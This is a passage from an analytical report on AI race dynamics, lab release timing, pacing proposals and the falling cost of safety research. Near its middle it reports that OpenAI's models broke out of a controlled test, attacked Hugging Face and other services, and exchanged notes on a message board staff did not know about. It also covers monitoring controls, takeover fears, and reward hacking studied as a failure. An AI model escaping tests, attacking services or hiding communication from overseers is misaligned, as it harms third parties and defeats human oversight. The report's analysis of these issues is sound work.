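If this is more than 20, each lab releases at once whatever the other does, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. If it is between 10 and 20, a lab should release only if it expects the other to. The lower limit is 10 because two labs that release together split the expected loss. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' risks, the chance that both are safe is 59.5 percent, and the results are:

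| First mover's share | Gain from going first | What the labs do |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 8 | Both wait |
| 75% | 13 | Both wait or both release |
| 90% | 21 | Both release |

In the middle row, each lab expects 36 if both wait and 26 if both release. But a lab that waits while the other releases expects only 23, so each may release for fear that the other will, even though both would do better by waiting. A race is more likely when the models are more similar, because two safe models are then more likely to compete, which is when a lead is valuable. If the models' risks were unrelated, the gain in the bottom row would be about 18, and waiting would again be possible.

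Poor tests can cause the opposite problem. Suppose that the two models are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance of harm is 35 percent, tests catch 70 percent of unsafe models, and the first mover keeps only 55 percent of the market. Each lab then expects:

| | Lab that releases now | Lab that waits |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 9 | – |
| One releases | −8 | 26 |
| Neither releases | – | 5 |

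A lab does better by letting its rival find out whether the technology is safe. Since both reason this way, neither releases, and each gets a payoff of 5 instead of 9. This wait is too long for the labs, but Choi and colleagues find that society is usually better off if both wait when an unsafe model would do great harm to outsiders.

Competition therefore weakens the case for relying on liability alone. The right liability makes the labs' joint interest match society's, but each lab still gains by going first. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the first mover's advantage, for example through public support for open models, which make it easier for customers to switch. In the perfect-test example, cutting the first mover's share from 90 to 65 percent ends the race. Choi and colleagues see a case for regulating releases directly where governments can't reduce this advantage, or where fear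 of missing out drives the race.

### Do mandatory delays backfire?

One direct rule would be a compulsory waiting period before each release. Qi (2026), in the unrefereed preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that such a rule would make released models worse. In Qi's main example, a model's quality rises from 0 towards 1 as its lab works on it, and the first lab to release gets 70 percent of the market. If the discount rate is 10 percent a year, two rival labs release after 0.38 years, when quality is only 0.32. A lab without a rival would wait 2.40 years, and the best wait for society is 2.64 years.

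Suppose labs must wait a fixed time after announcing that a model is finished, and cannot improve the model during the wait. Qi claims that labs would announce earlier by the length of the delay, so the release date would stay the same and quality would fall. A delay of 0.19 years would cut quality from 0.32 to 0.17.

The algebra in Qi's appendix does not support the claim. The delay reduces the payoffs from leading and following by the same discount factor, which cancels out, so the labs still announce after 0.38 years and release a model of the same quality 0.19 years later. If they could keep improving the model during the wait, they would announce earlier and release it at 0.38 years, again with the same quality. Either way, a short delay does not lower quality in Qi's model. It could do some good if a regulator used the time to test AI models and block unsafe ones, which Qi mentions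 but does not analyse.

Qi makes a better case for minimum quality standards. In the model, a lab that cannot release below a certain quality has nothing to gain from hurrying. A tax equal to the expected harm is weaker, delaying release only from 0.38 to 0.78 years, because a lab still benefits from being first. But quality in the model depends only on time, whereas a real lab might respond to a standard by racing to pass the tests or by building its AI system to do well on them.

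### Seeing and trusting a rival's pause

The heads of several labs have said that they would slow down if their rivals did too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask what that would take. In their model, two firms scale up a technology until each decides to stop for good. The danger is a step risk, meaning that each advance by the leading firm may set off a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but existing technology is harmless.

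A firm whose rival has stopped should continue as long as another year of progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the yearly hazard rate. If the hazard rate is 10 percent, it should stop when the gain falls to 10 percent. When firms can immediately see each other stop, two equally advanced rivals will go no further than this point, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will stop too.

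If detection is slow, a firm that stops keeps falling behind until its rival finds out, so it may be better off never stopping. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by changing its own plan and disaster is certain. If detection is fast, the firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under a further technical condition, the firms overshoot on average by an amount at most proportional to the detection delay.

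Whether firms stop depends on trust as well as speed. Suppose each firm suspects that the other is a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. As monitoring improves, outcomes can then get worse before they get better, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation instead of stopping first.

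Tan sees another risk in monitoring. A developer that knows its rival is far behind can take its time, but one that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. The model assumes a state risk, which exists whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of what safety research can handle and grows with the gap. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and firms can pace themselves by keeping level with it. Let a be the yearly growth of both firms' profits if they race, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development. Racing then adds (1 − g)a to profit growth. Two firms that are level with safety research do better by pacing only if racing would bring a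 hazard above (1 − g)a. If racing would make profits grow by 20 percent a year and safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development, the hazard would have to exceed 10 percent a year.

When the hazard is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At high levels, only pacing is, because the leading firm determines the level of danger and would rather pause. Greater danger favours restraint, as in the RAND study. Faster safety progress does too, but a race is possible even when safety advances nearly as fast as development.

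Labs often have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until deployment, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond, and a longer lag allows a larger lead. An agreement to slow down would therefore be more stable if labs had to disclose what their internal models can do.

### How much of the race is about winning

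A lab that speeds up improves its chance of winning the market and bears only part of the danger it adds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two incentives in a model of three labs that divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

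Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that is best for the labs as a group, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4 percent. A delay that long requires a very large cut in capability research, because computing power keeps growing. Halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research extends the period only from 18 months to about 22.

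At the racing pace, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazard rates) by 0.083. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a lab that counted all the danger would wait another month for a reduction of 0.0025. A lab that counted only a third of the danger would need three times as much, or 0.0075. Both figures are well below 0.083, so impatience and undercounting the danger can't fully explain why labs refuse to wait, and competition for the market must account for the rest.

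Removing the contest alone closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the other incentive, ignoring two-thirds of the danger, is removed first. A lab that ignores this much of the danger gives more weight to every advantage of speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap, but it would explain 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75.

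These figures describe a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then sets the contest's strength so that racing labs choose to put half of their computing into capability research. If labs would do so for another reason, the figures overstate the importance of winning. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest of the kind Gan models can explain the assumed pace.

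In the model, one lab slowing to the coordinated pace on its own achieves much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Audits without a limit on speed, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, do not slow the race in the model, because each lab gains as much as before by going faster. But if every lab raised the share of its computing devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the model's chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent.

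The labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### People in a simulated race

There is little direct evidence on whether people take more risks because a rival is ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants played a simplified AI race. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

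The more often a player chose Unsafe, the higher the risk of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models play the same game, a setback wipes out everything the player has earned, including the prize. The follow-up also extends the game to more than two players.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, but the data did not support them. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent. Players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

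The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers added afterwards, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Its clearest finding is that players copied a rival's risk-taking. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

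Every player in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had a rival, so the results do not show how people would have behaved without one. Each player also risked only their own earnings, so the experiment did not test Tan's argument about a shared catastrophe.

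## What the record of lab releases shows

Real release decisions are harder to study than choices in a game because outsiders see only some of the dates. Labs and reporters have published enough about seven releases since 2019 to compare them roughly. A dash marks a missing date or statement.

| Model | Ready | First outside testers | Public | Stated reason to wait | Learned meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
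| GPT-2, largest version | By February 2019 | May 2019 | 5 November 2019 | Misuse, such as fake news | Convincing text, little sign of misuse |
| Claude, first version | Spring 2022 | Late 2022 | 14 March 2023 | Not to speed up AI progress | Used for safety research |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | Safety research and testing | Harmful answers, which OpenAI reduced |
| gpt-oss (open weights) | – | – | 5 August 2025 | Nobody can recall the weights | Below OpenAI's "High" risk level |
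| Claude Mythos Preview | In internal use by March 2026 | April 2026 | Not at launch | Skill at finding software flaws | Over 10,000 serious flaws |
| GPT-6 Astra | Under test by 7 August 2026 | – | Early September 2026 | "Critical" cyber capability | Rating confirmed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | 23 October 2026 (hosted), 4 November (weights) | – | – |

### From months to weeks

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to write fake news and spam. It published the next two in May and August and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) reported that readers found the model's text convincing, that a detector could recognise about 95 percent of it, and that OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.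 Waiting therefore gave OpenAI some information, most of it reassuring. But in August two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the largest version, made with about $50,000 of computing. After that, OpenAI could no longer keep the capability from the public by withholding the original.

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it explained that it chose to use the model for safety research before selling it, and that it released Claude once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. Claude came out on 14 March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and on the same day as GPT-4.

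OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August, and then asked more than 50 outside experts to try to make it misbehave. An early version gave them dangerous advice, including on making chemicals, and OpenAI trained later versions to refuse. The release date is also unclear, because Microsoft revealed on the day of the release that its Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks.

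The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check new models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. If testers take two months on average to find a hidden danger, and are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking, six months of testing would catch 95 percent of such dangers and one week would catch 11 percent. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. If automation made testing ten times as fast, a week would catch 69 percent, so automation could make up much of the difference but probably not all of it.

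In the same year, OpenAI twice postponed gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. It gave no safety reason for the first delay. For the second, in July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed to run more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI then trained a version of the model for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Even that version stayed below the company's "High" risk level, and OpenAI released gpt-oss about three weeks after the date it had postponed in July.

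### Releasing a model in parts

A staged release gives a few users access to a model first and more users access later. It exercises part of the option, because the lab gives up the right to wait only for what it releases. OpenAI staged its release of GPT-2 by model size, and labs have since staged releases in other ways.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. Within weeks the model had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them. The benefit of delaying wider release by another month therefore depends on how many flaws people can repair in that month.

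OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly but restricted its most advanced cyber functions. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at this level as able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed the rating, strengthened its protections and began the broad release in the first days of September, about four weeks after the first warning. Only a small group of testers got the restricted functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

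Under the framework, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at this level while it worked out safeguards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that improves a model through feedback, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said it had not paused all research, training or products, but Forlini reports that it had never before paused any development for safety reasons.

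Among the releases in the table, this is the clearest case of a lab changing its schedule because of a bad test result. The lab had decided in advance what would make it stop, as Adner and Levinthal recommend. However, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI denied that the new safeguards were a direct reaction to that attack, but the attack probably made a pause easier to accept.

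Moonshot, a Chinese lab, first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers and published the weights 12 days later, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). This order makes sense because Moonshot could still withdraw the model during those 12 days. But if hidden dangers take two months on average to appear, only 18 percent would appear in that time. Public use may well expose faults faster than a team of testers, which would raise the figure.

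Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the model whose weights Moonshot published was still far more capable of cyberattacks than its predecessor.

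It is harder to tell how long Google had its latest models before releasing them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis called Gemini 4 Carbon "the new #1" in October 2026, but that only indicates roughly when outsiders could use it.

### What a lab gains and risks by using a model itself

A lab that keeps a model from the public can still use it internally, so it loses less by waiting to release it. In March 2026, before the restricted release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much the model helped them. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By May, its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software.

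It is less certain whether such gains speed up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic estimated that its staff would need about ten times the observed benefit to double the overall pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up people's work fivefold would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would come close to doubling the pace.

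METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later examined the question from inside Anthropic. It concluded that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Globaia. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

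Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the lab divides its compute. These figures are useful because a release date is a poor measure of a lab's progress when the lab is already using its next model. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

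Internal use also exposes the lab, and sometimes other people, to the danger that the delay was supposed to avoid. In the release example, waiting to test the model was worth 72, compared with 20 for releasing it at once. Suppose that using the model internally during the test earns another 10, but there is a 20 percent chance that the model is unsafe and would do damage in the meantime. Internal use is then worthwhile only if that damage is below 50. If the damage could reach 300, as much as after a public release, waiting is worth 72 + 10 − 60 = 22, only 2 more than releasing at once, so using a dangerous model freely inside the lab can remove nearly all the benefit of holding it back.

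The attack on Hugging Face shows that serious harm can occur before release. According to Forlini, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and attacked Hugging Face and four other services, and they had been exchanging notes for months on a message board that staff did not know about. Under OpenAI's new procedures, monitoring tools should warn staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the training run or test. OpenAI expects the new controls to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20 percent.

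### What Anthropic has done, and what Amodei proposes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published two essays on slowing AI development in the autumn of 2026. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was that he feared a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

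Amodei also said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. In his view, researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He now thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. His argument resembles Bostrom's case for a late pause, but Amodei wants to slow development, not stop it.

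The first essay committed Anthropic to only one step, giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. In the second, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law and described further voluntary steps. The steps are more modest than the law he would like:

| Subject | Proposed law | Anthropic's own steps by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required at every frontier lab | Work with them has begun |
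| Wait before a new model may help to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | A promise of 14 days, as an experiment |
| Power to block training or release | Government or licensed testers | Voluntary pauses only |
| Capability limits | No training or release without matching safety gains | One training run postponed by at least six weeks |

Anthropic has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems, and that no safety incident had prompted it.

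Anthropic plans to continue the release pause until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Dozens of technical staff have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial when leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. However, the resulting model may fall less than six weeks behind because Anthropic can improve its methods before the training run begins.

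The 14-day wait applies to capability research, so staff can use a new model for safety and security work immediately. The wait will delay capability research by less than 14 days, because the previous model remains available. If a new model lets researchers work twice as fast as its predecessor did, a 14-day wait delays their work by seven days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 30 to 45.

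### OpenAI's response and the critics

A few days before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for restraint. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reported that, after the essay, Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. More than 1,100 employees of four leading labs had already signed a letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow development if necessary, Fortune (2026) reported.

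In November, Pachocki (2026) of OpenAI published figures for pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a way to measure progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based on such measures, and that no lab cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its AI systems well enough. This resembles the adaptive speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, except that each lab would impose the limit on itself.

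Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing its loss curve. Kaplan supports shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A lab could therefore stay within a limit on loss while making its models much more capable through reinforcement learning.

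Critics doubt that the voluntary steps achieve much. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a loss of control, six waits of 14 days gain humanity 84 days. This assumes no progress during the waits. If the previous model stayed in use and each new one doubled the speed of research, the gain would be only 42 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

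*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises the strategy behind the steps. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading lab's good practices put pressure on others to copy them. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic also accelerates the race to superintelligence by staying in the lead, and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that setting an example from second place would have some effect, though a weaker one.

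Others doubt that labs will keep their word. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces an August 2026 letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders reminded three labs of earlier promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not comply with its safety procedures. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to halt development at a critical threshold until it had strong safeguards. OpenAI did delay Astra and halt some training, but this response was narrower than Sanders wanted.

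In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and doubts that outside evaluators can be independent. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them. An evaluator at a lab would probably either depend on the industry for a high salary, or earn far less than the lab's employees and eventually apply for a job there.

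The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which labs signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before the companies have to meet any common standard.

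### Do the dates fit the theory?

The table does not show labs waiting longer to release models they cannot withdraw, though in theory they should. Before publishing weights, OpenAI waited nearly nine months with GPT-2 and postponed gpt-oss by about three weeks, while Moonshot waited 12 days. Labs generally held hosted models, which they can withdraw, for longer. Anthropic held its first Claude for most of a year, and OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months and Astra for about four weeks after the first warning.

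However, these models differed in how much harm they could do. Gpt-oss was weaker than OpenAI's best hosted models, so OpenAI may have had less reason to test it for long. The labs' decisions fit the theory better than the totals do. OpenAI said it postponed gpt-oss because the release would be irreversible, and Moonshot published its weights last.

A lab should also wait less when a rival is close. All the waits of seven months or more began by 2022, when few companies could build a comparable model, and the waits since 2025 have mostly lasted weeks. But progress has also become faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. At that ratio, Astra's four-week wait covered about as much progress as six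 and a half months did in the earlier period, which is close to the length of the wait for GPT-4. Measured this way, OpenAI has not become much less patient. The comparison is crude because it uses 13 models and ignores everything they learn after pretraining.

Anthropic released the first Claude after rivals had caught up, which looks like a response to competition. Its stated reason for waiting could also explain the timing, because it had not wanted to accelerate the field, and that concern was much weaker once other labs had released similar models. But in late 2026 Anthropic paused its frontier releases although its rivals were close behind. If its only concern had been getting overtaken, it would have released its internal models as soon as it could.

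Each delay may have had other causes. Anthropic was short of compute in 2026, so restricting Mythos Preview to a few customers also saved capacity. A lab may hold back an expensive model until it can charge a price customers will pay, or until it has built the product around the model. Suppose a lab starts three tasks at the same time: safety tests that take four weeks, product work that takes five, and finding enough servers, which takes eight. The release comes after eight weeks with or without the tests. The lab could double the length of its tests without delaying the release, and could then truthfully say it had spent eight weeks on safety.

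The record is also selective, because a lab has far more reason to announce a delay that makes it look careful than to announce that it skipped one. Reported dates can also be wrong. Gibson wrote on 14 September that OpenAI had delayed Astra's launch the previous week, although OpenAI had already begun releasing it.

Outsiders seldom know when a model was ready. Labs can keep training a model until the day of release, and deciding when to stop is partly a decision about when to release. Anthropic's chart gives dates for its three internal models, but those dates do not show when the lab could have released them, or whether it would have done so without the pause.

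## Which costs of safety research are falling

A lab considering whether to postpone safety research needs to know how fast the cost of that research is falling, which is the rate g in the rule b = (r + g)C. A safety result requires researchers' time, AI labour, computing power for experiments, access to a model strong enough to be worth studying, and some way to check the work. Their costs are changing at very different speeds, and some are probably rising.

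### AI labour

The cost of a given level of AI capability has been falling about 40-fold a year, according to OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). In Epoch AI's price comparisons from March 2025, the decline ranges from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score required. These figures measure the cost of matching an older model's score, so a researcher who always uses the newest model saves much less and may well spend more.

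The median OpenAI researcher used $14 of AI a day in late March 2026, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor. The figure was above $600 by mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, and $2,400 by October, according to a second OpenAI report with the same title, published in November. OpenAI values this use at the prices it charges customers, so its own cost is probably lower. For comparison, Anthropic paid researchers $150 an hour in a 2026 experiment, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

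The agents also complete more of their tasks. In October they completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, doubling the success rate halves the cost of a finished task, even if prices don't change. However, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

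The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run its models (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. A safety project that needs a lot of difficult engineering therefore saves less than one that mostly involves monitoring experiments.

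### Researchers' time

The number of hours a result takes matters more here than pay per hour. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence for one well-defined engineering task, but much safety research is less well defined.

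A researcher who spends only part of the day coding gains less than the speed-up in coding. METR (2026) gives a formula for this. Let β be the share of time that went on coding before AI, s the speed-up in coding, and ε a measure of how easily extra code can replace other work, such as deciding what to test. The researcher's overall speed-up is

[βs^(ε−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(ε−1))

Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times as fast. The researcher gets only 1.8 times as much done if extra code cannot replace other work at all (ε = 0), but 5.5 times as much if it replaces other work easily (ε = 2). METR doesn't know which value of ε is right for AI research and tries a range.

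People still seem to do most of the deciding. In OpenAI's September figures, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Staff interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' research judgement. Even so, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that staff think the agents replace a good deal of human time.

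At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure partly relies on Claude's own ratings.

### Agents that do alignment research

Two experiments at Anthropic tested whether AI agents can do alignment research, which is research on making models behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's error-prone labels. People face a similar problem when they supervise AI more capable than themselves. Scores run from 0, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

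Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour including computing. Two people working eight-hour days for a week at $150 an hour would cost $16,800, so the agents achieved a much better result for slightly more money.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods with Anthropic's production systems and a much larger model, Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they set up this test badly, but they also found that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

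In the second experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents tried to fix ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. The score was the share of the gap the method closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The best methods closed between 26 percent of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96 percent, for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

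Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five of them had cost about $130 by then, while a person's eight hours cost $1,200. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the people couldn't test an idea and improve it, and the winning agent method was the best of roughly 150. The $4 also leaves out computing for experiments, so the drop from $22 in the earlier experiment doesn't show that the price fell.

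These results carried over better than the earlier ones. For each failure, the top method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though these were all still small by current standards.

A separate trial was closer to a lab's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on only about 2,400 examples closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the trial measured only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

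In all of this work, a computer could calculate the score. Chen and colleagues warn that rare or newly discovered failures have no benchmark for agents to work on, and that other failures may appear only after a model has been working for days. When each trial takes half an hour, five agents can test 150 methods within two days. If each trial took three days, the same search would take 90 days and 144 times as much computing.

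### Computing and access

Computing for experiments is getting cheaper much more slowly than AI labour, since chips improve only about 1.35-fold a year for the same money. The cost to a lab also depends on what else it could do with the chips. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing used for reinforcement learning on such models fell by 59 percent in a week, and other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Safety experiments therefore compete for chips with other projects that can use them immediately, and those projects may become more valuable even as chips get cheaper.

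Access to the strongest models has no market price. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but outside researchers can study an unreleased one only if the lab agrees. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days to test the model's capabilities and used five tasks (METR, 2026). A deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At $150 an hour, that work would cost about $165,000. METR took no payment from Anthropic for either job, so an audit can look free to a lab even though it takes the time of a small group of qualified people.

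### Why evaluation is getting dearer

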